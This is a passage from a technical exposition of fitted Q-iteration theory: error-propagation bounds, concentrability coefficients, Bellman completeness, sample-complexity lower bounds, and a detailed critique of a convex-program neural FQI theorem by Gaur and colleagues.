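Q* − Q_k ≥ γP_(k−1)(Q* − Q_(k−1)) + ε_k.

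Repeating the upper bound back to round 0 gives

Q* − Q_K ≤ ε_K + γP*ε_(K−1) + γ²(P*)²ε_(K−2) + … + γ^K (P*)^K (Q* − Q_0).

The lower bound has the same form, with the greedy policies of successive rounds in place of the optimal policy. These operators only take averages, so they cannot increase the largest error. If no |ε_k| exceeds ε anywhere, summing the geometric series gives

‖Q* − Q_K‖ ≤ ε/(1 − γ) + γ^K ‖Q* − Q_0‖.

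The width-one networks that alternated between (10, 0) and (0, 10) attain this bound, even though the iteration has no fixed point. In every round the network outputs 0 at a state whose target is 1, so ε = 1, and the largest error in Q_K is 10, which is 1/(1 − 0.9).

### From Q_K to its greedy policy

Let π be the greedy policy for Q_K. Both Q* and Q^π satisfy their own Bellman equations, so Q* − Q^π = γP*Q* − γP_π Q^π. Since π is greedy for Q_K, the difference P_π Q_K − P*Q_K is never negative. Adding γ times this difference to the right-hand side gives

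Q* − Q^π ≤ γP*(Q* − Q_K) + γP_π(Q_K − Q^π).

Now split Q_K − Q^π into (Q_K − Q*) + (Q* − Q^π) and substitute the inequality into itself repeatedly:

Q* − Q^π ≤ Σ γ^(j+1) (P_π)^j (P* − P_π)(Q* − Q_K), summed over j = 0, 1, 2, …

In the maximum norm, the right-hand side is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times ‖Q* − Q_K‖. Combining this with the bound on Q_K and letting K grow gives a limiting loss of at most

2γ/(1 − γ)² · ε.

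One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because Q_K accumulates the discounted errors of all earlier regressions. The other appears because the policy can choose a wrong action at every time step. The factor of 2 appears because Q_K can overestimate the chosen action and underestimate the best one at the same time. The γ in the numerator appears because Q*(s, a) and Q^π(s, a) both start with action a, so the loss begins one step later. The multiplier 2γ/(1 − γ)² is 180 at γ = 0.9 and 19,800 at γ = 0.99.

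These bounds can be much larger than the actual loss. In the engine example with one value per action, the fit averages the rewards 1 and 0.2, so the largest error is 0.4 in every round. The bound is therefore 72, but the actual loss is 2.08, and no loss can exceed 15 because rewards lie between −0.5 and 1.

This iteration converges, which permits a better bound. If its limit is Q, then T changes Q by at most ε. The Bellman operator of Q's greedy policy π does the same, because it gives the same result as T when applied to Q. Both operators contract by γ, so their fixed points, Q* and Q^π, lie within ε/(1 − γ) of Q. The loss is therefore at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 8 for the engine. Munos proves the corresponding bound for state values and notes that it is tighter than the bound without convergence whenever γ > 1/2. At γ = 0.9, convergence makes the bound nine times smaller, though a guarantee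 holds without it.

### From the evaluation distribution to the sampling distribution

Least squares controls the mean-square error under the sampling distribution ν but does little to limit the largest error. Munos therefore bounds an average loss under an evaluation distribution μ, such as the distribution of state-action pairs where the policy will start.

In the combined bound, the error ε_k has weight γ^m at the state-action pairs that some sequence of policies reaches m = (j + 1) + (K − k) steps after starting from μ. As the number of rounds goes to infinity, exactly m combinations of j and k give each value of m. The total weight is 2 Σ mγ^m, which is again 2γ/(1 − γ)².

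Let c(m) be the largest ratio, over all pairs and all sequences of m policies, between the probability of a pair m steps after μ and its probability under ν. The mean of ε_k² at the pairs reached after m steps is then at most c(m) · ‖ε_k‖_ν². Averaging c(m) with weights proportional to mγ^m gives the concentrability coefficient

φ = (1 − γ)² Σ mγ^(m−1) c(m), summed over m = 1, 2, …

Since a mean absolute error is at most the root mean square,

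E_μ[Q* − Q^π] ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ)² · √φ · max_k ‖ε_k‖_ν + 2γ^(K+1)/(1 − γ) · ‖Q* − Q_0‖.

Taking the maximum over k ignores how quickly the effect of earlier errors fades. The total weight of ε_k is proportional to γ^(K−k), so at γ = 0.9 an error made 22 rounds before the end counts about a tenth as much as one in the last round. Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári, in *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration*, keep these weights in their bound and suggest using more samples or a richer function class in later rounds. They also replace the largest density ratio with the root mean square of the ratio under ν. If a policy puts all probability on one of N equally sampled states, the largest ratio is N and the root mean square is √N.

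### What concentrability requires

Munos computes the coefficient for a chain of N states. In each interior state, the agent can try to move left or right. The move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the agent stays in place. The two end states are absorbing and give a reward of 1 per step, while the others give no reward. Both μ and ν are uniform over the states.

The policy that always moves left concentrates the most probability in one place. After m steps, the leftmost state has collected the agents that started there and those that have since arrived, so c(m) is at most 1 + 0.9m. Substituting this into the definition gives

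φ ≤ 1 + 0.9(1 + γ)/(1 − γ),

which is 18.1 at γ = 0.9 and 180.1 at γ = 0.99, for any N. (Counting state-action pairs at most doubles these values if ν splits each state evenly between the two actions.) A simpler coefficient, the largest one-step transition probability divided by the probability of the next state under ν, equals N here because the end states return to themselves with certainty.

The chain also shows how much the change of norm tightens the bound. Suppose we fit a linear function of position to the values of a chain with a million states. Its largest error is at least 0.5, so the maximum-norm bound at γ = 0.9 is at least 90, which is uninformative because no policy can lose more than 10. The least-squares error is only 0.0014, because the fit is poor at just two states, and with φ = 18.1 it gives a bound of about 1.1.

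Continuous states are harder to cover. If the next state is a deterministic function of the state and action, each transition puts all its probability on one point. A sampling distribution with a density gives that point probability zero, so the one-step coefficient is infinite. If the evaluation also begins from a single state, every c(m) is infinite. Munos and Szepesvári (2008) acknowledge in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration* that the one-step condition excludes fully and partly deterministic problems. The averaged coefficient φ can still be finite when the starting states are spread out and no policy concentrates them too quickly.

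Good controllers often do gather them. Take states uniform on the cube [−1, 1]^d, and let one action multiply every coordinate by 0.95, as a brake or stabiliser might. After m steps the states fill a cube whose volume is 0.95^(dm) of the original, so c(m) is at least 0.95^(−dm). At γ = 0.9 this gives:

| State dimension d | φ is at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 1,444 |
| 3 or more | Infinite |

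Sampling more often near the origin would help with this policy, but ν must cover every policy, including any that steer towards other points.

Noise makes the one-step coefficient finite but not necessarily small. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 in every coordinate and ν uniform on a unit cube, the peak density is about 4 in one dimension, 253 in four and a million in ten. A sample bound with no explicit d can therefore still depend exponentially on d through φ. For example, *An L^2 Analysis of Reinforcement Learning in High Dimensions* (Long, Han and E, 2021) obtains a rate that does not depend on the state dimension by assuming bounded density ratios, among other conditions.

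The concentrability coefficient can be small even in problems with very many states. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, consider environments in which a few hidden states generate the observations, such as a small grid world shown as images. For some sampling distribution, the coefficient is then at most the number of hidden states times the number of actions. With 20 grid cells and four actions, this bound is 80, however many different images the agent could see.

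### Completeness and the inherent Bellman error

Concentrability limits how much the errors ε_k are magnified. Keeping them small in the first place depends on the function class F. Even with unlimited data and exact minimisation, ‖ε_k‖_ν is the distance from TQ_(k−1) to F. The inherent Bellman error is the largest such distance over the class,

sup over Q in F of ( min over f in F of ‖f − TQ‖_ν ),

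and it is zero for a Bellman complete class. Realizability, which only puts Q* in F, does not keep it small.

In the engine example, let Q_0, Q_1 and Q_2 be the first three tables of exact value iteration, starting from Q_0 = 0, and let ν weight the four pairs equally.

| Function class | Contains Q* | Inherent Bellman error |
|---|---|---|
| Q* alone | Yes | 0 |
| Q* and Q_0 | Yes | 0.62 |
| Q*, Q_0 and Q_1 | Yes | 0.70 |
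| Q*, Q_0, Q_1 and Q_2 | Yes | 0.39 |

The class containing only Q* is complete, because TQ* = Q*. Adding the zero function breaks completeness, because its Bellman image, Q_1, is not in the class. Adding Q_1 closes that gap, but the class must then also contain Q_2, and this new gap is wider. No finite number of these additions restores completeness, because the exact iterates keep approaching Q* without repeating.

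If the function class is {Q*, Q_0} with Q_0 = 0, FQI started at Q_0 stays at zero. The first target, Q_1, is much closer to zero than to Q*, so the exact projection returns zero, and every later round repeats this step.

According to Chen and Jiang, completeness holds for a class that assigns one value per action to each group of states exactly when all states in a group have the same rewards and the same probabilities of moving to each group, a condition known as bisimulation. Grouping the good and worn engines violates this condition because keeping a good engine earns a different reward from keeping a worn one.

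In the diverging two-state example, the class of multiples (w, 2w) has a shortfall of 0.63γ|w| under equal weights, which grows without limit as |w| increases. Munos and Szepesvári point out that the inherent Bellman error is infinite in such counterexamples, so the bound does not rule out divergence.

Their theorem for fitted value iteration, which fits state values V instead of Q-functions, combines the two conditions. With enough samples from a generative model and enough rounds, with probability at least 1 − δ,

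‖V* − V^π‖_μ ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ)² · √φ · (inherent Bellman error) + ε.

Here ε is the part of the root-mean-square policy loss that more samples and rounds can remove. The number of samples is polynomial in 1/ε, log(1/δ) and a measure of the class's size. To reduce the sampling part of one round's error to η, the algorithm needs about η^(−6) samples, compared with η^(−4) for ordinary regression analysed with the same proof technique. It needs more samples because it estimates each action's value by an average and then takes the largest estimate, which is biased upwards. Fitting Q-functions avoids this bias because FQI takes the maximum of a known function at the observed next state.

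Munos and Szepesvári also give a case where a large class is nearly complete. If small changes in the state cause only small changes in the reward and the next-state distribution, then T maps every bounded function to a smooth one with a known limit on its slope. A class that approximates all such smooth functions well therefore has a small inherent Bellman error. They measure changes in the next-state distribution by total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event. Two different point masses are as far apart as possible in this measure, so the argument, like the one-step concentrability condition, needs noisy transitions.

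When both conditions hold exactly, Chen and Jiang obtain a simple sample bound for FQI on a fixed batch that it reuses in every round. For a finite class of |F| functions, as K grows, a number of samples of order

n = φ · ln(|F|/δ) / (ε²(1 − γ)⁴)

suffices with probability at least 1 − δ. Here ε is the policy loss as a fraction of V_max, the largest reward divided by 1 − γ. The error-propagation bound explains this formula. Each regression has a root-mean-square error of about V_max · √(ln(|F|/δ)/n), and propagation multiplies it by √φ/(1 − γ)², up to constants. Setting the product equal to εV_max and solving for n gives the result. With φ = 18.1, ln(|F|/δ) = 20, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, n is about 360 million times a constant. At γ = 0.99, with φ unchanged, it is 10,000 times larger.

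### Lower bounds on dropping either condition

Chen and Jiang show that the need for concentrability is not just an artifact of crude proofs. Their example is a tree of depth H = ⌊1/(1 − γ)⌋ in which each action leads to a different branch. Every leaf gives a reward of 1 with probability ½, except one that gives it with probability ½ + ε. Finding that leaf takes on the order of |A|^H · ln(1/δ)/ε² samples, where |A| is the number of actions. With two actions, the tree has 1,024 leaves at γ = 0.9 and about 10^30 at γ = 0.99.

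The learner in this example has one function class that contains Q* and another that contains all the Bellman images. It may also choose the data distribution or explore actively. A simulator does not help, because the transitions are already known and only the leaf rewards are informative. For every leaf, some policy reaches it with certainty, so φ is at least |A|^H for any sampling distribution, and the difficulty comes from the problem rather than from a bad choice of data.

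The need for completeness was harder to settle. Chen and Jiang conjectured that realizability and concentrability alone are not enough for learning from a batch, and Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. For every γ between ½ and 1, they construct a family of problems with at most S states, two actions, a class of only two functions, and a concentrability coefficient of at most 16. The class contains the Q-function of every policy, which is more than realizability requires. Even so, for fixed constants c and c', any algorithm with fewer than c · S^(1/3) samples returns a policy whose value is at least c'/(1 − γ) below optimal on some problem in the family. Since S can be arbitrarily large, no sample bound in terms of φ, γ, ε and the size of the class holds for all problems.

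The data in this theorem are independent transitions, and some come from states that no policy can reach. These states create misleading correlations with the reachable ones, and the learner cannot tell which dynamics produced the data. One might hope to avoid the problem by collecting data only with actual policies. Foster and colleagues prove a second lower bound for that case, of order

min{ S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32), 2^(1/(1−γ)) },

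where C ≥ 64 is the limit on concentrability. Realistic data thus leave the possibility of learning when C or the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is small, but do not give a polynomial guarantee.

A batch normally has only one next state per state-action pair, but a generative model lets the learner draw two independent next states from the same pair and form two targets, y and y'. The average of (Q(s, a) − y)(Q(s, a) − y') is the squared Bellman error at that pair, so the learner can search a realizable class directly for a function with Q = TQ. FQI does not perform this search, and it fails on the class {Q*, Q_0} even with a generative model. The lower bound of Foster and colleagues applies to every algorithm that learns from a batch, whereas FQI itself needs completeness whether it uses a batch or a generative model.

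Full concentrability is also a strong requirement, since a batch often covers a good policy well and bad policies poorly. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) shows that covering only the optimal policy is not enough, even when the class is realizable and complete and contains only four functions.

In this construction, the learner first chooses between two actions that give reward 1 with probabilities ½ and ½ + Δ. The better action leads through a large group of intermediate states to a state where an action z is known to give reward 1. The other leads through a second group to a state where one of two actions gives reward 1, but the batch has no data on either. Both routes have the same optimal value after the first step, so every function in the class assigns the same value to all the intermediate states.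 The learner must find out which first action leads to the state where z gives reward 1. It can estimate the reward difference Δ, which takes about 1/Δ² samples, or link a first-step transition to a later one through a shared intermediate state, which is unlikely when there are many such states.

For a policy loss of at most ε, the number of independent transitions must be at least of order

(1/ε) · min{ √S, 1/Δ² }.

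Complete trajectories would reveal the link in this simple version, but Liu and colleagues use a longer construction to prove a similar bound for trajectories, adding 2^H inside the minimum and a polynomial factor of H in the denominator. The data can narrow Q* down to a small set of candidates without identifying one policy that is safe for all of them. Learnability returns when completeness is combined with a further assumption, such as a sufficiently large gap between the best action and the rest, or a penalty for departing from a reference policy.

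### Average reward

Without discounting (γ = 1), 2γ/(1 − γ)² has no finite value. Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Average-Reward Fitted Q-Iteration*, study the average reward per step over an infinite run. They assume that the optimal average is the same from every starting state and that a corresponding Bellman equation has a solution.

Their algorithm pulls every regression back towards the starting function:

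Q_k = (1 − λ_k)Q_0 + λ_k · (fit to TQ_(k−1)), with λ_k = k/(k + 2).

If Q_0 = 0, this simply shrinks the fitted function, much like weight decay. Let C be the one-step coefficient, the largest ratio between a one-step transition probability and ν. In mean-square norm, the loss in average reward is at most

√C · [ 8/(K + 2) · ‖Q* − Q_0‖_ν + (2K/3) · max_k ‖ε_k‖_ν ],

where Q* now denotes a solution of the average-reward equation. Old errors no longer fade geometrically, so more rounds reduce the first term but increase the second. If every regression has error η, the best K is proportional to 1/√η, and the loss is proportional to √η. With discounting it was proportional to η.

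The method therefore needs many samples. A loss of ε requires K of order 1/ε and regression errors of order ε². The Q-values can also grow in proportion to K, so the squared regression error is of order K²/n. Together these give the ε^(−6) rate that Lee and Ryu prove for independent transitions under completeness. A variant that also normalises the values in every round has a rate of ε^(−4). With data from one long trajectory, the two rates become ε^(−12) and ε^(−8).

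### Finite horizons and deep V-learning

A fixed horizon of H steps has the opposite effect on the bound. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (Kolomeytsev, 2026) includes the number of remaining steps in the state. Every transition lowers this number, so errors stop accumulating after H transitions. Only the last H − 1 rounds affect the policy loss, and the starting function has no effect once K is at least H − 1.

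Cutting off the sum in the discounted proof in the same way replaces 2γ/(1 − γ)² with 2 Σ mγ^m over m = 1, …, H − 1, which is at most H(H − 1) even without discounting. For H = 10 and γ = 0.9, the new factor is 47.5 instead of 180. But the data must now cover every stage of the episode. If one sampling distribution divides its mass equally among H stages, each stage receives 1/H of the samples, which raises the density ratios by a factor of H.

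Deep V-learning, the method Kolomeytsev analyses, fits a value for each state and uses a predictive model to choose actions. It has a source of error that FQI does not. Its targets come from actions the agent took, including exploratory ones, so their mean is the Bellman update for the agent's own policy rather than the optimal update TV. The two updates can differ even with unlimited data and exact optimisation. Kolomeytsev splits each round's error into six parts: fitting, reuse of transitions, construction of the targets, replay, action selection and exploration. More samples can reduce the fitting error, but the policy loss vanishes only if the other five parts also become small in the last H − 1 rounds.

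## A guarantee through convex training: the theorem of Gaur, Agarwal and Aggarwal

Error propagation analysis shows that small regression errors lead to a good policy, but we still need to show that the errors are small. This is hard for a neural network partly because the loss is non-convex. Gaur and colleagues avoid the non-convex loss by fitting the network through a convex program. Their theorem bounds the policy loss in terms of the number of rounds, samples and optimisation steps, plus two error terms whose sizes are taken as given.

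### From a network to a convex program

Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, derived the program for regression with weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights. Stack the n inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the targets in a vector y. The usual training problem is to minimise

½ ‖Σ α_j (Xu_j)₊ − y‖² + (β/2) Σ (‖u_j‖² + α_j²), summed over j = 1, …, m,

where (·)₊ sets negative entries to zero and β > 0 is the strength of the penalty. The ReLU and the product of α_j with u_j both make this problem non-convex.

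For fixed data, a ReLU neuron's outputs are piecewise linear in its weight vector u. Let the activation pattern of u be the diagonal matrix D whose ith diagonal entry is 1 if x_i · u ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. The neuron's outputs on the data are DXu, which is linear in u as long as D stays the same. All vectors with pattern D lie in the cone defined by the linear inequalities (2D − I)Xu ≥ 0. There are only finitely many patterns, D_1, …, D_P.

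As for the product, multiplying u_j by a positive number and dividing α_j by it leaves the network unchanged. The cheapest scaling has ‖u_j‖ = |α_j|, and the penalty is then β|α_j|‖u_j‖. So the single vector |α_j|u_j and the sign of α_j describe the whole neuron. With v_i for a neuron of positive sign and w_i for one of negative sign, the problem becomes: minimise

½ ‖Σ D_i X(v_i − w_i) − y‖² + β Σ (‖v_i‖ + ‖w_i‖), summed over i = 1, …, P,

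with every v_i and w_i in the cone of D_i. This is convex. The penalty adds up norms without squaring them, as in the group lasso, so it tends to set whole vectors to exactly zero. Each zero vector is a neuron the network can do without.

The two problems have the same minimum if the network is wide enough. Summing the vectors of all neurons that share a pattern and a sign gives a vector in the same cone, leaves the outputs on the data unchanged, and, by the triangle inequality, does not increase the penalty. The convex minimum is therefore at most the network's minimum. Conversely, each nonzero vector in a convex solution can be turned into one neuron without changing the objective. If the sparsest convex solution has m* nonzero vectors, the minima agree for every width m ≥ m*. Pilanci and Ergen show that m* is at most n + 1.

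### Three data points

In a small example, the inputs are −1, 0 and 1 with a constant coordinate appended, so the rows of X are (−1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the targets are 1, 0 and 1. A neuron with weights (a, b) computes the positive part of ax + b. Since ax + b changes sign at most once, a neuron cannot be active at the two ends and inactive in the middle, or the reverse. Only six of the eight conceivable activation patterns can therefore occur. The convex program has two vectors of two numbers for each pattern, which makes 24 variables.

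With β = 0.1, the solution has three nonzero vectors, all with positive sign:

| Active at | Vector | Contribution at −1, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 only | (−0.8, 0) | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1 only | (0.8, 0) | 0, 0, 0.8 |
| All three | (0, 0.1) | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |

The fitted values are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9. The objective is 0.185, the sum of 0.015 for the misfit and 0.17 for the penalty. The second vector converts to a neuron whose input weights are the vector divided by the square root of its length, (0.894, 0), and whose output weight is that square root, 0.894.

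Here m* is 3. The best network of width one is a constant, with an objective of 0.398. At width two the minimum is 0.1853, just above the convex value of 0.185, and from width three onwards it equals that value.

### The number of patterns

For data of rank r, which is at most the input dimension d, the number of patterns satisfies

P ≤ 2 · Σ C(n−1, k), summed over k = 0, …, r−1,

where C(n−1, k) is the binomial coefficient. In the example this is 2 · (1 + 2) = 6. With 1,000 points it allows 332 million patterns in four dimensions and about 5·10²¹ in ten.

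Pilanci and Ergen bound the computing time of a standard solver by a multiple of d³r³(n/r)^(3r). This bound is polynomial in n when the rank r is fixed, whereas the best earlier exact method also took time exponential in m. For data of full rank, the bound is exponential in d, and no algorithm can avoid this exponential dependence unless P = NP, even for networks with two neurons.

They therefore suggest sampling the patterns by drawing random Gaussian vectors g, then solving the program with only the patterns these vectors produce on the data. This method often did better than backpropagation in their experiments, and Gaur and colleagues adopt it.

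### The algorithm and the four parts of its error

Write Q_max for R_max/(1 − γ), where rewards lie between 0 and R_max. In round k the algorithm proceeds as follows.

1. Draw n_k state-action pairs from ν, ask a generative model for a reward and a next state for each, and compute the targets from Q_(k−1).
2. Sample a set D̃ of activation patterns.
3. Run T_k steps of projected gradient descent on ‖Σ D_i X p_i − y‖², keeping the sum of the absolute values of all coefficients at or below Q_max.
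4. Split each p_i into a difference v_i − w_i of two vectors in the cone of D_i, and convert these into neurons.

The third step drops the cone constraints and the group penalty. The bound on the coefficients keeps every prediction on the data within Q_max, because inputs lie between 0 and 1.

The analysis inserts three intermediate functions between the target TQ_(k−1) and the output Q_k. The first, Q_(k,1), is the network closest to TQ_(k−1) in mean square under ν. The second, Q_(k,2), minimises the expected squared loss against the noisy targets, and Q_(k,3) minimises the loss on the actual sample. The one-step error is the sum of four differences:

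| Part | Difference | What controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation | TQ_(k−1) − Q_(k,1) | Assumed: on average at most √ε_bias |
| Estimation | Q_(k,1) − Q_(k,2) | Zero |
| Sampling | Q_(k,2) − Q_(k,3) | n_k |
| Optimisation | Q_(k,3) − Q_k | T_k, plus an assumed pattern error ε_D̃ |

The estimation part is zero because Q_(k−1) stays fixed during the round, so minimising the expected loss against the noisy targets is the same as fitting TQ_(k−1).

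### The theorem

Gaur and colleagues make four assumptions:

1. The network fitted with the sampled patterns differs from the network fitted with all patterns by at most ε_D̃ in mean absolute value, under any distribution.
2. For every function Q with values between 0 and Q_max, the class contains a network whose mean squared distance from Q is at most ε_bias, under any distribution.
3. A generative model is available.
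4. After any number of steps under any sequence of policies, starting from μ, the density of state-action pairs relative to ν is at most φ.

Suppose that, in every round,

K ≥ ln(6φR_max/(ε(1 − γ)²)) / ln(1/γ) − 1,

n_k ≥ 288 (C_k η β_k φ γ)² / (ε²(1 − γ)⁴),

T_k ≥ (6 l_k L_k φ γ ‖u_k*‖ / (C'_k ε(1 − γ)²))² − 1,

with a suitable step size and ε small enough. Then the greedy policy π for Q_K satisfies

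E_μ[Q* − Q^π] ≤ ε + 2φγ/(1 − γ)² · (√ε_bias + ε_D̃).

Here ε is only the removable part of the average policy loss, and the theorem says nothing about whether the functions Q_k settle.

η is the steepest slope of the squared loss, and β_k bounds the Euclidean norm of the fitted weights. L_k is the slope of the convex objective, and ‖u_k*‖ is the size of its solution. C_k and C'_k convert differences in loss into distances between functions or weights, and l_k converts distances between weights into distances between functions. Gaur and colleagues give a total sample count of Õ(ε^(−2)(1 − γ)^(−4)), where the tilde omits logarithmic factors. Strictly, the K rounds contribute one more factor of 1/(1 − γ), because ln(1/γ) is close to 1 − γ.

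With γ = 0.9, R_max = 1, φ = 10 and ε = 0.1, no policy can lose more than Q_max = 10.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Rounds K | 104 |
| Samples per round | 2.3·10¹⁰ · (C_k η β_k)² |
| Gradient steps per round | 2.9·10⁹ · (l_k L_k ‖u_k*‖/C'_k)² |
| Multiplier of √ε_bias and of ε_D̃ | 1,800 |

The proof does not need φ inside the logarithm for K, and without it 82 rounds are enough. The other entries depend heavily on φ, because the proof combines the largest density ratio with the mean absolute error, which gives a factor of φ where Munos has √φ. The assumption also bounds the ratio after every number of steps instead of averaging over them. For the chain of a million states, Munos's averaged coefficient was at most 18.1, but φ in this theorem is about a million, because always moving left eventually puts nearly all the probability at one end.

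### An assumption that no finite network can meet

Assumption 2 requires that a network of some fixed width m can approximate every bounded function under every distribution. One such distribution puts equal weight on N equally spaced points on a line segment in the state-action space, and one such function takes the value 0 or Q_max at each point, chosen by a separate fair coin toss.

Along a line, each neuron's output bends at most once, so the network's output has at most m + 1 straight pieces. If N is much larger than m, nearly all points lie on pieces that cover many points. A straight piece cannot fit a long run of values set by coin tosses. Its best fit is close to the constant Q_max/2, which misses every value by Q_max/2, so the mean squared error is close to Q_max²/4.

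Labels that simply alternate between 0 and Q_max give an exact bound. Fitting a straight line to one piece, instead of the constant, reduces the total squared error by at most 2 · Q_max²/4, however many points the piece covers. Every network of width m therefore has a mean squared error of at least

(Q_max²/4) · (1 − 2(m + 1)/N).

With Q_max = 10, a thousand neurons and a million points, that is 24.95 out of a possible 25. Since N can be arbitrarily large, ε_bias is at least Q_max²/4 at every finite width. The constant Q_max/2 has an error of at most Q_max²/4 for every permitted function, so no finite-width network improves on this constant by the measure of Assumption 2.

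In the numerical example, √ε_bias is 5 and the theorem bounds the policy loss by about 9,000, although no policy can lose more than 10. Even with φ = 1, the approximation term exceeds Q_max for every γ above 0.382. The theorem as written is therefore vacuous on any state space that contains a line segment. On a finite state space, the bound can be informative only if the network is wide enough to act as a table with an entry for every state-action pair.

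The problem is simple to fix because the proof applies Assumption 2 only to TQ_(k−1) and only under ν. The class only needs to approximate the Bellman images of the functions the algorithm can produce. The term √ε_bias then becomes the inherent Bellman error, and the theorem takes the same form as the earlier bounds for fitted value iteration.

However, the repaired assumption now depends on the decision problem. With Q_0 = 0, the first target is the reward function. If rewards alternate between 0 and 1 along a line, the mean squared error in the first round is again close to its maximum, which is now ¼. Smooth rewards and noisy transitions make the images easier to approximate, but keeping this term at 0.1 in the example still requires √ε_bias to be at most 0.000056, with Q-values as large as 10.

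### What the constants contain

The rate ε^(−2) depends on C_k staying bounded as ε shrinks. The proof first shows that the difference in loss between Q_(k,2) and Q_(k,3) is of order 1/√n. It then bounds the distance between the two functions by C_k times this difference. But squared loss is flat near its minimum. If a fitted constant is off by 0.01, its excess loss is 0.0001, so C_k must be at least 100. If it is off by 0.001, C_k must be at least 1,000.

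In general, C_k grows like one over the error that round k has to reach. Substituting this into the condition on n_k gives a sample size that scales as ε^(−4). In the example, the number of samples per round rises from 2.3·10¹⁰ to about 7·10¹⁹·(η β_k)². Long and colleagues obtain this slower rate explicitly, since their bound for FQI with two-layer networks or kernels shrinks as n^(−1/4), which means about ε^(−4) samples.

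A rate of ε^(−2) is still plausible for a class of fixed size. Sharper regression arguments show that the excess loss for such a class falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n, and Chen and Jiang's bound for finite classes has the ε^(−2) rate. Establishing this rate requires a different proof from the one Gaur and colleagues give.

The guarantee depends on width and dimension through β_k. The conversion to a network gives each active neuron an output weight of 1 or −1, so β_k² is at least the number of active neurons. A network generally needs at least n/d active neurons to match n noisy targets exactly, because each neuron has only d adjustable parameters. The required n_k then grows in proportion to n, and for small ε no sample size satisfies the condition, so the theorem doesn't show why a network that fits all its noise should generalise.

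Because the algorithm caps the coefficients, a standard estimate replaces β_k by a multiple of Q_max · √(log d) at any width, as long as splitting the vectors does not increase their total size. But the cap also limits how steep the network can be. Its output changes by at most Q_max when every input coordinate changes by at most 1, so at γ = 0.9 it cannot represent, at any width, a Q-function that jumps by 5 when one coordinate moves by 0.1.

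This also accounts for the most visible difference between the two versions of the paper:

| | First version (2022) | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Six | Four |
| Solver | FISTA, an accelerated gradient method | Projected gradient descent |
| Steps per round grow as | n_k · ε^(−1/2) | ε^(−2) |
| Samples | Õ(ε^(−2)(1 − γ)^(−8)) | Õ(ε^(−2)(1 − γ)^(−4)) |

The first version had separate assumptions on the size of the convex solution and on the behaviour of the loss over the class. The revision uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can match random signs, in place of the second assumption. It also corrects the formula for K, which multiplied by ln(1/γ) instead of dividing by it and would have given a single round in the example.

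The gain of four powers of 1 − γ comes mostly from counting the slope η of the squared loss and the size of the network as separate factors. For values up to Q_max, η is up to 2Q_max, and the network size is naturally of order Q_max. Their squares contribute (1 − γ)^(−4) to the sample size, which brings the exponent back to −8. The abstract, which is the same in the first version and the 2023 conference paper, gives only the rate in ε.

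The use of C'_k in the bound on optimisation steps requires the assumption that a network with nearly the lowest loss also has nearly the right weights, but in an overparameterised model many sets of weights share the lowest loss.

For the same three data points, suppose the solver returns p = (0.5, 0.5) for the pattern active only at x = 1. The pattern masks the other two points, so p contributes 1 at x = 1 and 0 at the other two. An ordinary neuron with these weights would also output 0.5 at x = 0, so the algorithm has to split p. One valid split is v = (1, 0) and w = (0.5, −0.5). Gaur and colleagues take one of the two vectors to be zero in every such split, but that is impossible here. Allowing two neurons per pattern solves this problem.

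The neuron w outputs zero at all three data points, so the network with v alone fits them equally well. At x = 2, the network with both neurons predicts 1.5, while the one with v alone predicts 2. If some transition leads to x = 2, the next round's targets for it differ by 0.45 at γ = 0.9. The two networks have the same loss but different weights, so no positive C'_k exists.

### What sampling the patterns leaves out

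The theorem requires 2.3·10¹⁰ samples when all constants are set to 1. With that many samples in four dimensions, there can be about 4·10³⁰ patterns. Gaur and colleagues point to experiments on a million samples in which roughly as many patterns as input dimensions were enough, and they expect ε_D̃ to be negligible in practice.

Once the patterns are fixed, however, the program is ordinary linear least squares in the vectors p_i. Four patterns in four dimensions give 16 coefficients and at most eight neurons. That may be a good regression model, but it is not a wide network, and ε_D̃ includes any error due to its small size.

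The loss need not be small. A Gaussian draw activates all three data points or none with probability ½, so two draws both do this with probability ¼. In that case, the model can fit only straight lines. The best line for the targets 1, 0 and 1 is the constant 2/3, which differs from the full fit by 0.44 on average. The theorem multiplies this difference by 1,800.

*Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives a partial answer. Under its conditions, randomly sampled patterns bring the regularised objective to within a factor of order √(log 2n) of the optimum, with high probability. This factor grows very slowly and is only about 5 at n = 2.3·10¹⁰. But FQI has noisy targets, so even the best fit has a positive loss, and a solution with several times that loss can be far from TQ_(k−1). A bound on the ratio of two functions' objectives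 therefore does not control the distance between the functions, which is what Assumption 1 concerns.

### "Order-optimal" and "no structural assumption"

Gaur and colleagues call the ε^(−2) rate order-optimal. The exponent is the best possible, since even estimating the mean of a single noisy reward to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² observations. This optimality applies only to the dependence on ε, with γ, φ, the width and the dimension fixed, and only to the part of the loss that ε measures. It does not cover computing time, which is exponential in d for the exact program and an open question for the sampled one. Because of how C_k behaves, the proof also does not establish the ε^(−2) rate.

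According to the abstract, the result also needs no structural assumption on the decision process, such as linearity or low rank. This is true in the sense that no equation in the theorem restricts the rewards or transitions to a particular form. In *Lecture 7* of a course on statistical reinforcement learning, Jamieson explains that FQI replaces structural assumptions on transitions and rewards with two quantitative ones, on the data distribution and the function class. In the theorem, both depend on the decision process, through φ and the repaired ε_bias. A linear decision process with bounded weights would keep ε_bias small by construction, but without that assumption the reader has to check that it is small.

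### Later work by the same group

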